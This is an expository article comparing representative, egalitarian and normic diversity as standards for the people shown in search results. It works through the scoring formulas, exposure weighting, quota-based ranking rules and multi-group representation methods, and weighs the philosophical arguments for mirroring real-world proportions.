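# Representative and egalitarian diversity in search results and rankings

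## What are representative and egalitarian diversity?

Representative diversity and egalitarian diversity are two standards for judging the mix of people in a set of search results. Suppose someone searches for images of a "CEO". Under the representative standard, the results should show men and women in the proportions in which they hold the job, while under the egalitarian standard they should show equal numbers of each, however few CEOs are women. Philosophers of science drew the distinction in 2018 with research teams and citizens' panels in mind, and machine learning researchers have since applied it to the output of algorithms, including search results.

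If gender has two categories, an egalitarian page of twenty pictures of bosses has ten women and ten men. The number of women on a representative page depends on which bosses one counts. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* that women led 6.8% of the 500 largest companies in the world and 11% of the 500 largest in the United States. The smallest company on the world list had revenue of $33 billion, compared with $7.47 billion on the American list. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators*, which covers about 1.5 million American workers and counts the two occupations together, puts the share of women at 29.6% in 2024. A representative page of twenty could therefore have one, two or six women, depending on which of these populations it is meant to match. The population chosen for the comparison is called the reference population, and much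 of the disagreement about representative results is about which one to use.

The question arises for open-ended people queries, such as "CEO", which return pictures of people without specifying who they are. "Gail Boudreaux" and "female CEO" are not open-ended, because the first names the woman who runs the insurer Elevance Health and the second specifies gender.

The basic design of a search engine doesn't take gender or ethnicity into account. Google says its search engine uses programs called crawlers to download text, images and videos from across the web, then analyses this material and stores it in a very large database called an index. To work out what a picture shows, it uses the picture's written description, the contents of the surrounding page and computer vision. When a query comes in, the engine picks out matching items and puts those most likely to be relevant first, as Coghlan,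 Chia and colleagues explain in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025). Nobody decides how many women will appear on the results page for "CEO"; the number depends on which pictures exist, how their publishers described them and how the engine scored them. Coghlan and colleagues also report that the top result gets most of the attention, which falls quickly below it. A result's exposure is the attention it can expect from its position, so ten women in the bottom rows have much less exposure than ten women at the top.

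### Context, concept and measure

The terms come from *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018). It was written for philosophers of science, who had argued at length about whether diversity improves research but had paid little attention to what the word meant. The paper first distinguishes the context, concept and measure of diversity. The context is the background situation, which suggests the attributes that matter. An incoming class of students suggests different attributes than a biotechnology firm does. An attribute is a respect in which people differ, such as gender or religion, and its categories are the groups into which it divides them. A concept of diversity is an understanding of what makes a group diverse, whatever the attribute. A measure is a formula that quantifies a concept, and one concept can have several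 reasonable measures.

Two people can therefore agree that gender is the attribute to look at on the "CEO" page and agree on how many women are on it, but still disagree about whether the page is diverse. A more accurate count would not settle the disagreement, because they have different concepts of diversity.

Steel and colleagues divide concepts of diversity into two families. Under a within-group concept, how diverse a group is depends only on the group itself, once the attribute and its categories are given. Under a comparative concept, it depends on how the group compares with an outside population, so changing the reference population can change the result. In their example, the faculty of an engineering department may have a representative share of women relative to recent engineering PhDs but fall well short relative to the university's undergraduates.

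Egalitarian diversity is one of the within-group concepts of diversity. A set of results is more diverse in this sense the closer its categories are to having equal shares. Following the sociologist Jay Teachman, Steel and colleagues say that diversity is lowest when everyone falls into one category and highest when each of the *n* categories has a share of 1/*n*. An even spread over four categories is also more diverse than an even spread over three.

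Representative diversity is comparative. A set of results is diverse to the extent that its mix of categories matches that of the reference population. Normic diversity, the last of their concepts, is also comparative, but a set is diverse to the extent that its members differ from a group treated as the social norm. That group may be the majority or simply have higher standing.

A street festival can illustrate normic, egalitarian and representative diversity. Vaisakhi is a harvest and New Year festival that Sikhs celebrate in April. In 2017, the parade in Vancouver drew about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. The crowd was religiously diverse in the normic sense, with Christians as the norm, because most of the people in it, unlike Canadians in general, were not Christians. It was not diverse in the egalitarian sense, because nearly everyone belonged to one religion, whereas an even spread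 would have included several. It was diverse in the representative sense, because the main Sikh sects were present in about the same proportions as among North American Sikhs.

The representative answer depends partly on its set-up. It uses sects as its categories, while the other two use religions, and its reference population is North American Sikhs. The same crowd would be badly unrepresentative if it were categorized by religion and compared with the whole population of Canada. The choice of categories and reference population can therefore greatly affect whether a group counts as representative.

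When an attribute has two categories, egalitarian and representative diversity require the same mix only if the categories are equally common in the reference population, as men and women roughly are among adults. Someone who wants ten women on the "CEO" page may hold the egalitarian view, or may hold the representative view and think that all adults are the right reference population. It is worth asking which view they hold.

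The egalitarian concept needs no reference population, but it does need a list of categories, and the choice of list affects the result just as much. With two gender categories, equal shares of twenty pictures means ten each. Adding nonbinary people as a third category makes it six or seven each. For ethnicity or religion, there is no obvious place to stop dividing, and every new category shrinks the share of all the others. Steel and colleagues note that categories could be weighted by how similar they are, so that a group of Christians and Jews might count as less diverse than a group of Christians and Sikhs, but someone would then have to decide how similar the categories are.

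If men are the norm for "CEO", a page of twenty women has the maximum normic diversity but the minimum egalitarian diversity. The normic concept is also the only one of the three on which a single person can be called diverse. Steel and colleagues therefore looked for examples of its use by typing phrases such as "diverse scientist" and "diverse student" into search engines. One paper they found contrasted its "diverse" scientists with the stereotype of the scientist as an old, white, eccentric man. The norm doesn't have to be the majority. In a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men, men could still be the norm, and a group of women would be diverse in the normic sense.

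The concepts can also be combined. Steel and colleagues discuss a citizens' panel in British Columbia on biobanks, the collections of human tissue that medical researchers draw on. The organisers recruited roughly in line with the census, but deliberately over-represented First Nations people and people with genetic or chronic disabilities, taking at least two of each, because the topic might affect these groups disproportionately. The result was a representative panel with a normic correction. Another hybrid would take its list of categories from the population and then give each an equal share. Either hybrid could serve as a rule for selecting pictures.

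### One population, three groups

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, brought this classification into machine learning and gave a numerical example of the differences. Their example starts with a population of four ethnic groups, the largest making up 40% and the other three 20% each. It then compares three smaller groups drawn from that population, whose ethnic shares, listed in the same order, are 25/25/25/25, 60/20/20/0 and 0/20/20/60.

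A simple way to measure the distance between two mixes is to add up the absolute differences in each category and halve the total. The result is the fraction of the group that would have to be swapped out to turn one mix into the other. The 60/20/20/0 group differs from the population by 20, 0, 0 and 20 percentage points, which gives a distance of 0.20. The 0/20/20/60 group differs by 40, 0, 0 and 40, which gives 0.40, and the even group differs by 15, 5, 5 and 5, which gives 0.15. The table also shows the distance from equal shares and the share of people outside the largest ethnic group, which is assumed to be the socially dominant one.

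| Mix | Distance from equal shares (egalitarian) | Distance from the population (representative) | Share outside the dominant group (normic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/20/20/20 (the population) | 0.15 | 0 | 60% |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 60/20/20/0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0/20/20/60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 100% |

Under the egalitarian concept, 60/20/20/0 and 0/20/20/60 are equally diverse, because it doesn't matter which category has which share. The representative concept ranks 60/20/20/0 higher because it is closer to the population. On a page of twenty pictures, that mix would need four swaps to match the population, while 0/20/20/60 would need eight. The normic concept ranks 0/20/20/60 higher because it includes nobody from the dominant group.

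A sentence in the preprint suggests that 0/20/20/60 might be more diverse than 60/20/20/0 in the representative sense, which is the wrong way round. This looks like a slip, because Fazelpour and De-Arteaga then say that once one group is dominant and another marginalised, "however", one might view 0/20/20/60 as the more diverse. The "however" makes sense only if the representative concept had favoured 60/20/20/0. That mix is closer to the population under any distance formula that grows with the size of the differences, because 0/20/20/60 differs from the population in the same two categories, by twice as much in each.

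The even group, at 0.15, is closer to the population than either of the lopsided ones. If these three were the only options, someone with the representative view would pick the even group, just as an egalitarian would. People who hold the two views have different ideals but can still agree about the available options, and they will often agree that a very skewed page is bad.

In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) deal directly with search results. They distinguish diversity from heterogeneity, by which they mean variety of any kind. Twenty portraits of executives might be heterogeneous just because their lighting and backgrounds vary a great deal. Diversity, in their sense, concerns attributes tied to differences in social power, such as gender and race, and a set is more diverse the closer it comes to a target mix. The designer chooses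 the target, which can be uniform, making the measure egalitarian, or follow the real-world distribution, making it representative. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga classify the whole approach as normic because of its concern with power. That seems right about how Mitchell and colleagues select attributes, though matching a set to a target would serve any of the concepts.

Mitchell and colleagues also identify a problem that all of these concepts miss and that a rule requiring equal or proportional shares does not solve. One of their examples is a set of image results for "construction worker" that shows several genders and skin colours. The men are working on realistic modern building sites, while the women appear as historical nostalgia, toys or clip art, or stand by passively. The set is diverse when counted by category, but Mitchell and colleagues say it lacks inclusion, their term for how well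 the results represent a particular viewer.

### Pages do not deliberate

People who favour diversity in a research team or a jury usually have ethical or political reasons, as well as epistemic reasons (those about knowledge). A diverse group is supposed to find out more or make fewer mistakes. Representative and egalitarian diversity each have their own epistemic argument, and nearly all of these arguments depend on the assumption that the group thinks.

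The egalitarian argument is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and methods, so an evenly mixed group searches more widely and is less likely to leave a shared assumption unexamined. Steel and colleagues connect this argument with a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. Under certain conditions, a random selection from a varied pool does better than a team of the best individuals. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add a mechanism that works even when members know much the same things. In a homogeneous group, people overestimate how much the others already know, so they leave things out, and they hesitate to disagree. Visible differences lead them to share and check more. The normic argument comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that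 people disadvantaged by an institution can come to understand how it works better than those it benefits, at least in some settings.

The executives in a set of twenty photographs don't pool what they know or catch one another's errors. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga make this point in a footnote about training data, the examples from which a system learns. The people pictured in a data set aren't engaged in finding anything out, so the usual epistemic pathways don't apply, and any effect of the mix must come through the algorithm. The same reasoning applies to a page of results, with the searcher in place of the algorithm. If the mix on the page has any epistemic benefit, the searcher must be the one who benefits.

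The political arguments need reworking for search results too. Much of the appeal of representative diversity comes from democracy, where a body that resembles the public has a better claim to speak for it. But the people pictured on a results page don't speak for anyone or make decisions. The usual ethical argument for egalitarian diversity is equal participation, which is also hard to apply to people who may not know that their picture is there.

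Steel and colleagues discuss news coverage, a case closer to search. Critics have faulted journalists for giving climate sceptics as much attention as mainstream climate scientists, arguing that coverage should be representative of scientific opinion. As with search results, the views in a newspaper don't come from a group deliberating together, and the reader is the one who gains or loses. So a diversity concept can have an epistemic justification outside a deliberating group. But the case for proportional coverage depends on evidence having produced the lopsided split among climate scientists, which makes the split a guide to the truth about the climate. The lopsided split among chief executives didn't result from weighing evidence in that way, and is at most a fact that a searcher might want to know. A defence of either conception for search has to start from how the page affects the people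 who use it or the groups it depicts, and the literature on teams and panels can't supply a ready-made one.

### Two uses of "egalitarian"

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga use "egalitarian" in two senses. In their taxonomy, it means balanced representation, with diversity highest when every category has the same share. In discussing search engines, they argue that demographic information may be conceptually irrelevant to a query, and that an egalitarian concept may then be justified. They compare the engine to a dictionary, which does not define "surgeon" as a man however many surgeons are men. Here they ask for results "unaffected by such contingent frequencies", which is a different property from equal shares.

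Search results are frequency-insensitive if they would stay the same even if each group's share in the world changed. For example, if the share of women among chief executives rose to 40%, a rule that always shows ten women and ten men for "CEO" would still show the same mix, so it is frequency-insensitive. So is a rule that always shows five women and fifteen men, or one that always shows drawings of an empty office. A frequency-sensitive rule can also produce equal shares. An engine that copied the gender mix of all adults would show about ten women and ten men today, but its results would change if that mix changed.

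Egalitarian diversity means that each group gets an equal share of the results. Results are "frequency-insensitive" if they ignore how common each group is. Any fixed mix does this, whether or not the shares are equal, so it takes a further argument to get from frequency-insensitivity to equal shares.

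## How is each conception turned into a ranking?

To apply either conception, a search engine needs a formula that scores a page for diversity and a procedure that finds relevant pages with a good score. The formulas are short, but small choices within them can matter as much as the choice between the two conceptions.

### Scoring a page

The most common measure of egalitarian diversity, according to Steel and colleagues, is Blau's index, named after the sociologist Peter Blau. If the categories have shares p₁ to pₙ, the index is

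B = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This measure is the chance that two people drawn at random from the page, with repeats allowed, belong to different categories. It ranges from 0, when everyone is in one category, to 1 − 1/n, when n categories have equal shares. That maximum is 0.5 for two categories and 0.8 for five. The Census Diversity Index is the same except that it never draws the same person twice. Amstat News (2025) reports a value of 0.440 for race in the United States in 2020, which means that two Americans picked at random would differ in race 44% of the time.

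A measure of representative diversity needs target shares t₁ to tₙ, taken from the reference population. The simplest is the distance already used for the four ethnic groups:

D = ½ (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |pₙ − tₙ|)

Suppose the reference population is 28% women, the figure for American chief executives that *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) takes from an earlier audit. Suppose also that three pages of ten pictures each show one, three and five women respectively.

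| Women on the page | Blau's index (higher is more diverse) | Distance from target (lower is closer) | Skew (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

For the page with one woman, Blau's index is 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18, and the distance from the target is 0.28 − 0.10, which is coincidentally also 0.18. Going from one woman to three improves both measures. Going from three to five raises Blau's index slightly but moves the page well away from the target. If only the pages with one and five women were available, an engine that maximised Blau's index would choose the page with five, while an engine that minimised the distance would choose the page with one.

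That second choice depends on the distance formula. Skew, in the last column, compares shares by division instead of subtraction. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) defines it as the largest value of |log(p/t)| over the groups, averaged over queries, with the make-up of the searched data set as the target. One woman in ten is about a third of the target share, while five in ten is less than double it, so skew puts the page with five women closer to the target. Someone with the representative view still has to decide whether to measure a shortfall in percentage points or in proportion to the group's size. Skew also becomes infinite if a group has no pictures, which is more likely on a small page.

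Egalitarians also have to choose a measure. If a page shows twelve pictures across four ethnic categories, a 6/6/0/0 split and a 9/1/1/1 split are both six swaps away from equal shares. Blau's index is 0.50 for the first and 0.42 for the second, so it ranks the page that leaves out two groups above the page that one group dominates. An egalitarian who cares most about including every group would want a different measure.

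### Where on the page

None of these scores depends on a picture's position. To measure exposure, researchers commonly give the picture at rank r a weight of 1/log₂(1 + r). The top picture has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29. A group's share of exposure is the total weight of its pictures divided by the total for the page, which is 4.54 for ten pictures.

Five women in places 6 to 10 have a combined weight of 1.60, so they get about 35% of the exposure although they are in half the pictures. Three women in the first three places would get 47%. Either diversity formula can use exposure shares instead of counts, and this may change the result. With the five women in the bottom half, the page is egalitarian by count and 0.22 from the 28% target. By exposure, which reflects reading from the top, it is only 0.07 from the target and so fairly close to representative.

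The logarithmic discount is a convention, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also uses to measure group exposure. People may scan a grid of pictures quite differently from a list, so an engine would do better to use weights estimated from its own users.

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, found a gap between counts and exposure in a small experiment where a program retrieved Wikipedia biographies, five at a time, as source material for a chatbot. Ranking by relevance gave women 12.5% of the exposure. A rule that aimed to make about half of the biographies about women raised this only to 29%. Tikoo's explanation is that the added biographies could sit low in the list, though aiming for half of five can also mean including only two. A rule that tracked exposure while filling each place reached 52%, but the share of correctly sourced entries in the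 chatbot's answers fell from 86.5% to 61%.

### Minimum counts from the top down

A simpler way to stop a group from ending up at the bottom is to set minimum counts for every prefix of the ranking, meaning the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on. For two groups, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the candidates in each group by relevance.
2. For place k, multiply each group's target share by k and round down. This is the group's minimum for the first k places.
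3. If a group would otherwise fall short of its minimum, put its most relevant remaining candidate in place k.
4. If not, put the most relevant remaining candidate from either group there. Then move on to the next place.

Suppose the engine scores at least ten men as more relevant than any woman. With a 50% target, the minimum for women rises by one at places 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the page alternates between men and women. With a 28% target, it rises at place 4 (4 × 0.28 = 1.12) and place 8 (8 × 0.28 = 2.24), so the page has only two women. Rounding to the nearest whole number, rather than down, puts women in places 2, 6 and 9.

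| Rule | Places held by women | Number of women | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, women last | 6–10 | 5 | 35% |
| 50% minimum in every prefix | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 45% |
| 28% minimum, rounded down | 4, 8 | 2 | 16% |
| 28% minimum, rounded to nearest | 2, 6, 9 | 3 | 28% |

Women get either 16% or 28% of the exposure here, depending on the rounding rule. Always rounding down disadvantages whichever group has lower relevance scores, and small groups lose the largest fraction of their share.

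*An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) sets a minimum, rounded down, and a maximum, rounded up, for the number of members of a group. A 50% requirement for three places then allows one or two members, whereas requiring exactly 50% would be impossible to satisfy. The paper also shows that the counts should be cumulative, because separate quotas for separate stretches of the ranking can leave a group out of the upper part.

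Maximums become useful with three or more groups. If three groups each have a target of one third, every minimum is zero for the first two places, so the procedure could give both places to one group. The other two groups would then each need a member in the first three places, with only one place left. A maximum of one member per group in the first two places prevents this. With many groups, choosing the whole ranking at once with an optimisation program is safer than filling places one by one.

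### Ranges, and the person searching

Mitchell and colleagues replace the single target share with a range. The designer chooses a lower and an upper bound for each category, and a presence score measures how well the category's share fits them. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the share reaches the lower bound and 0 if it doesn't. Softer versions lower the score gradually when the share misses a bound. The page's diversity score is then the minimum, maximum or average of the presence scores. If one small group is missing, the average can stay high, but the minimum drops to zero.

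Ranges suit small pages, where exact population shares may be impossible to match. If the lower bounds were the population shares, 28% for women and 72% for men, a page of ten would need at least three women and eight men, which is one person too many. A range of 28% to 50% for women and 50% to 72% for men would allow three, four or five women. It would rule out the page with one woman, and relevance would determine the choice among the allowed pages.

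Inclusion gets a separate score. Each picture receives a number from −1 to 1 for how well it matches the searcher on an attribute, with negative numbers for stereotyped portrayals. In one worked example, a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin searches for "scientist", and the system must choose two of three portraits. All three show women, so any pair gets the top inclusion score for gender despite having no gender diversity. The portraits match her age and skin tone to different degrees, and the choice of pair depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging them favours one pair, while judging each pair by its worst score favours another.

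Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether people distinguish inclusion from diversity. They built sets of stock images for eight occupations that were diverse, inclusive, both or neither, and collected 491 valid survey responses comparing them. Sets with both qualities got the highest ratings for both. Respondents rated the sets that were only inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, as intended, but they did the same for the sets that were only diverse. The survey gives some support to a distinction between the two qualities, but suggests that people don't separate them as cleanly as the formulas do.

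### When attributes combine

Balancing attributes one at a time can still leave people out. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a Black woman who searches for films and gets a list in which half star Black men and half star white women. The list is evenly split by gender and by race, but none of the films stars a Black woman.

One remedy is a quota for every combination of categories, but each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Four yes-or-no attributes make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a page of ten results must leave out at least six. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which 27 attributes produce over 7 billion groups. Quotas for combined groups are also generally impossible for citizens' panels, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), because there are so many groups and the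 population share of many of them is unknown. The shortage of places affects both conceptions of diversity, while missing population figures affect only representative diversity.

Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, proposed a measure that doesn't require a place for every combination. Multi-group proportional representation (MPR) is the largest mismatch between the page and the reference population over a chosen collection of statistics:

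MPR(C, R, Q) = max over c in C of | average of c on page R − average of c in population Q |

Each c is a function that assigns a number to a person or picture, such as 1 for a woman and 0 for anyone else. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because C can be infinite.) A page can have an MPR of 0 just because C is too simple. Suppose Q has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If C only contains functions for women and for Black people, the film list has an MPR of 0. Adding a function for Black women raises it to 0.25, because they make up a quarter of Q and none of the list.

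Like Mitchell and colleagues' target, Q can have equal groups or match census proportions, so MPR can serve either conception. In practice, Q is a sample of pictures, and Oesterling and colleagues prove a guarantee about its size. To measure MPR to within ε for M queries with high probability, the sample size must be roughly proportional to (V + log M)/ε², where V measures how flexible the collection C is. Halving the error requires about four times as many pictures, but going from a thousand queries to a million adds little. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the measurement, not the choice of Q, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that any bias in Q will carry over into the results.

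The MOPR algorithm starts with the most relevant pictures and finds the function in C with the largest mismatch. If the mismatch exceeds a limit, the algorithm adds a constraint on that function and chooses the most relevant pictures again. It repeats this until every mismatch is small enough or it runs out of rounds. Because it adds only the constraints it needs, it never has to list every combination. It uses a shortcut that can work poorly when the limit is very strict.

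Oesterling and colleagues tested MOPR by retrieving 50 faces for each of ten occupations from a public data set, with equal shares as the target. Ordinary search returned 68% men, and only 3% of the faces were outside the four largest racial categories. MOPR returned exactly 50% men and 20% from each of five racial categories. Combinations of gender and race were less even. Each should have made up 10% of the results, but Asian women averaged 7% and Asian men 13%, probably because the paper's main experiments use linear functions, which add up single attributes and don't measure combinations directly. The combinations were still much more even than in ordinary search, where Indian women averaged under 3%.

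For proportional representation, the reference was FairFace, a collection of face photographs. Its designers balanced it by race, gender and age, so it doesn't represent any country's population. For each query, the researchers narrowed it to the 10,000 faces most similar to the query. If men's faces score as more similar to "programmer", this step could skew the target toward men. The experiments show that MOPR can match a target well, but they don't test a target based on the real workforce.

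Jung and colleagues have since applied MPR to programs that generate images. Averaged over occupations such as chef and nurse, their training method cut the mismatch across gender, age and race from 1.89 to 0.25, while the score for how well pictures fitted the prompt barely changed. With an earlier method that balanced only gender, the mismatch was 1.32. They also show how much the measured mismatch depends on the reference, using pictures of a programmer of the ENIAC, a 1940s computer programmed by six women. The method that balanced gender had a mismatch of 0.03 when the reference was an equal mix, and 0.32 when it was the top 100 Google Images results, which mostly showed women. Using search results as the reference is a reasonable shortcut for an image generator but would be circular for a search engine.

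*Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the target shares and takes no position on which shares are right. Its basic method draws a random list of attributes from the target distribution, then generates pictures until it can fill the list. This matches the target exactly over many requests, but it can take many attempts when a category is rare, so the paper also offers an approximate version.

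A search engine could draw its lists in the same way, and they would be representative on average, though individual pages might not be. If each of ten places had an independent 28% chance of going to a woman, about one page in 27 would have no women. The prefix rule avoids such pages by giving every searcher nearly the same mix. Which method is better depends on whether the aim is to make each page representative or to get the long-run shares right.

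### Guessing who is in the picture

Almost all these rules require data on each person's gender or ethnicity, which rarely accompanies pictures on the web. Celis and Keswani collected the top 100 Google results for each of 96 occupations in December 2019 and paid crowd workers to label them. Only 60% of the images received a gender label and 63% a skin-tone label. Many of the pictures are drawings or show people too small to make out. Software can label pictures much faster, but Celis and Keswani cite studies in which commercial face-analysis tools made more errors on dark-skinned women and could not recognise non-binary people.

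A quota can miss its target even when classification errors are equally common for men and women. Suppose an engine has 100 candidates, 20 women and 80 men, and its classifier mislabels 10% of each group. It labels 26 people as women, of whom 18 are women and 8 are men. If the engine fills half of a page of ten from these 26 and half from everyone else, the page will have 3.6 women on average instead of five. If the target were 28% women, the page would have about 21%. The rarer a group is among the candidates, the larger the share of people labelled as members who don't belong to it.

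Celis and Keswani argue that appearance is what matters, because a page of chief executives who all look like men does nothing to counter a stereotype, whatever their actual gender. This argument works for an egalitarian page, where the engine only has to balance what people see. It works less well for representative diversity, because census categories generally record how people describe themselves, and an engine that matches apparent ethnicity to census figures is comparing that with how people look.

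Recent work still has this problem. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses automatic estimates of perceived race in five categories, and acknowledges that these leave out groups such as Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) adds blind comparisons by human raters, because classifiers may not capture how people perceive diversity.

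### Doing without labels

Celis and Keswani's own method doesn't require labelling the candidates. The designer assembles a control set of 8 to 25 visibly varied pictures of people and can reuse it for every query. The algorithm scores each candidate for relevance and for similarity to each control picture. For each control picture, it adds the two scores and selects the candidates with the highest totals, so a varied control set tends to produce varied results. The method worked fairly well for gender. In occupations dominated by one gender, the other gender averaged about 45% of the selected pictures, compared with 30% in Google's results and 35–39% for rival algorithms. It made little difference to skin tone, perhaps because so few of the candidates were dark-skinned. Dark-skinned people made up 17% of its results, compared with 16% of Google's.

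The pictures in the control set define the target distribution, so this method can also work for either conception, but it doesn't guarantee exact shares.

Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, went further and dispensed with the target. Their method, PATHS, starts with an image model that turns each picture into 1,408 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. Using phrases that pair adjectives with words for people, the researchers reduced these to 12 numbers that mostly describe the person, and removed information about the background. They then adjusted the result using 30,000 sets of three pictures, for which annotators in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines had picked the person who differed most from the others. To build a page, the algorithm adds one picture at a time, choosing the highest value of

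(1 − α) × relevance + α × average distance from the pictures already chosen

where α sets the weight of diversity. For each query, annotators compared the resulting nine pictures with the nine most relevant ones. The main result is the percentage of ratings that called the new set more diverse minus the percentage that called it less diverse.

| Method | Occupations data set | Data set of varied portraits |
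|---|---|---|
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |
| Skin tone and gender only | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| The original image model | −30.6 | +55.6 |

PATHS works on both the occupations and the portraits. The original model did as well as PATHS on the portraits, where nearly all the visible differences were between people, but it did badly on occupations because it spread the results over differences that had nothing to do with people.

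Another group of methods changes the image model but not the ranking rule. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), for example, adjusts internal features linked to gender, age and race so that neutral queries retrieve a more even mix. In Oesterling and colleagues' tests, older methods of this type reduced the mismatch only partly and made results considerably less relevant, because they don't check the mix on the final results page.

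PATHS doesn't check the mix either, and it doesn't fit neatly under either conception. Rewarding distance produces a wide range of people, which resembles egalitarian diversity with categories weighted by similarity, but it doesn't aim for equal shares. It also ignores how common a group is in the world, so it would produce a representative page only by chance. PATHS uses annotators' judgments where other methods use a list of categories. In 100 sets where one person differed in apparent gender and another in skin tone, the annotators picked the gender difference 81 times and the skin-tone difference 11 times. An engine that follows such judgments will tend to vary gender before skin tone, although nobody chose that order.

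## Why should results mirror the world?

Most of these ranking rules can work towards any target, so the choice of target needs its own argument. The three main arguments for copying the world's proportions are based on accuracy, neutrality and fair portrayal. *Did You Find It on the Internet?*, by the philosopher Cansu Canca, provides a good example for testing them. In the United States, women made up 42% of university teachers who had tenure (a permanent post) or were on track for it. In May 2021, only about 20–22% of the pictures for "professor" on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo showed women, up from about 10–15% earlier. A page of twenty pictures that matched the faculty would show eight women, but these engines showed about four.

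The accuracy argument concerns what people learn from the page:

1. People take a page of results as a sample of whatever they searched for.
2. If the mix in the sample differs from the mix in the population, they come away with a mistaken idea of the population.
3. A search engine should not give people mistaken ideas about the things they look up.
4. Therefore, the mix on the page should match the mix in the population.

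The first premise needs experimental evidence about how far people infer proportions from pictures. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) notes that people's trust in search engines gives the engines power to shape perceptions. The second premise can hold even if searchers reason well. *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, Hear This Idea's summary of a podcast interview with the Cambridge philosopher, explains that a sound way of forming beliefs can still produce biased ones when it starts from a skewed sample. For example, someone who has seen sixteen male professors and four female ones can reasonably guess that a fifth of professors are women, even though the sample is skewed.

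The neutrality argument concerns what the company may decide on other people's behalf:

1. A search company should not impose its own ideal of society on the people who use its engine.
2. Any target other than the actual mix expresses such an ideal.
3. The actual mix is a fact that the company did not choose.
4. Therefore, the company should use the actual mix.

The fair-portrayal argument is made on behalf of the people in the pictures, or missing from them:

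1. Making a group seem absent from a role that its members hold wrongs them.
2. A page that gives a group less than its share makes it seem more absent than it is.
3. Therefore, no group should get less than its share.

This conclusion requires an exact match because the shares on a page add up to 100%, so any group with more than its share leaves another with less. The argument also applies when nobody is misled. A searcher who already knows the 42% figure will learn nothing false from a page of male professors, but a female professor can still object to it.

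However, the second premise is too strong. A page of "CEO" results with ten men and ten women would put men 22 percentage points below their 72% share of American chief executives, but nobody would conclude that men are absent from the top of business. If it is wrong to make a group seem absent, that justifies a minimum number of results for groups that people might otherwise overlook. For "professor", that minimum could rule out showing four women in twenty results while allowing either eight or ten.

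For small groups, the argument can even count against mirroring. If a group makes up 1% of professors, its share of a page of twenty pictures is 0.2 pictures. A search engine that rounds to the nearest whole number will never show the group, and one that draws professors at random will leave it out of about four pages in five. To make every group visible, a search engine would have to give this one more than its share.

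### Does a page of pictures assert anything?

Every picture on the "professor" page may show a professor, and no caption gives a percentage. A defender of the page could say that it contains no false statement and so can't misinform anyone. Whether this defence works depends partly on what kind of thing a ranking is, and philosophers disagree about that.

One view compares rankings with testimony, which in philosophy means telling people things that they believe on the teller's word. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *Google Told Me So!*, imagine that Betty asks her friend Ashish whether climate change is real. He hands her a set of articles without comment, with the most relevant and useful on top. She reads the first few and forms her beliefs from them. Ashish has not asserted anything about the climate, but his ordering has influenced what Betty thinks.

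Narayanan and De Cremer call this kind of influence "bent testimony", a term they take from the philosopher Regina Rini. Rini applied it to people who share news stories on social media. Readers tend to assume that sharing a story means vouching for it, though it is unclear whether it does. Narayanan and De Cremer argue that something similar happens in search. Most people open only a link or two near the top, so they see one or two claims and treat the engine as recommending them. It is also unclear whether such a recommendation vouches for a claim's truth. Google sometimes describes its ranking in terms of usefulness and sometimes in terms of trustworthiness.

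Narayanan and De Cremer argue that because people treat search engines as testifiers, we should expect engines to show the responsibility and sincerity we expect from a person whose word we often rely on. They do not argue that engines really testify.

The testimony view fits articles better than portraits. The top article in Betty's pile contains a claim about the climate, and its rank seems like an endorsement of that claim. A portrait contains no claim about how many professors are women, and a searcher who trusts only the top picture doesn't get a proportion from it. The testimony view supports mirroring only if people treat the whole set of pictures as a statement about the profession. Some may do that, but others just want pictures for a slideshow.

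If the problem is a misunderstanding of this kind, a search engine could either match the proportions or tell people that the page is not a sample. A label would be much easier to provide than a matched page for every occupation, but it might not work very well. Narayanan and De Cremer doubt that everyone would be able or willing to change how they search, and people who ignore the label would still get the wrong impression.

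In *Search engines and the public use of reason*, Elgesem suggests that an engine's results are testimony only about which information is most relevant to the query. On this view, the page with four women is inaccurate only if the engine has left out more relevant pictures of women. Correcting that mistake would give the page the same mix as the most relevant pictures available, and women could make up well below 42% of those.

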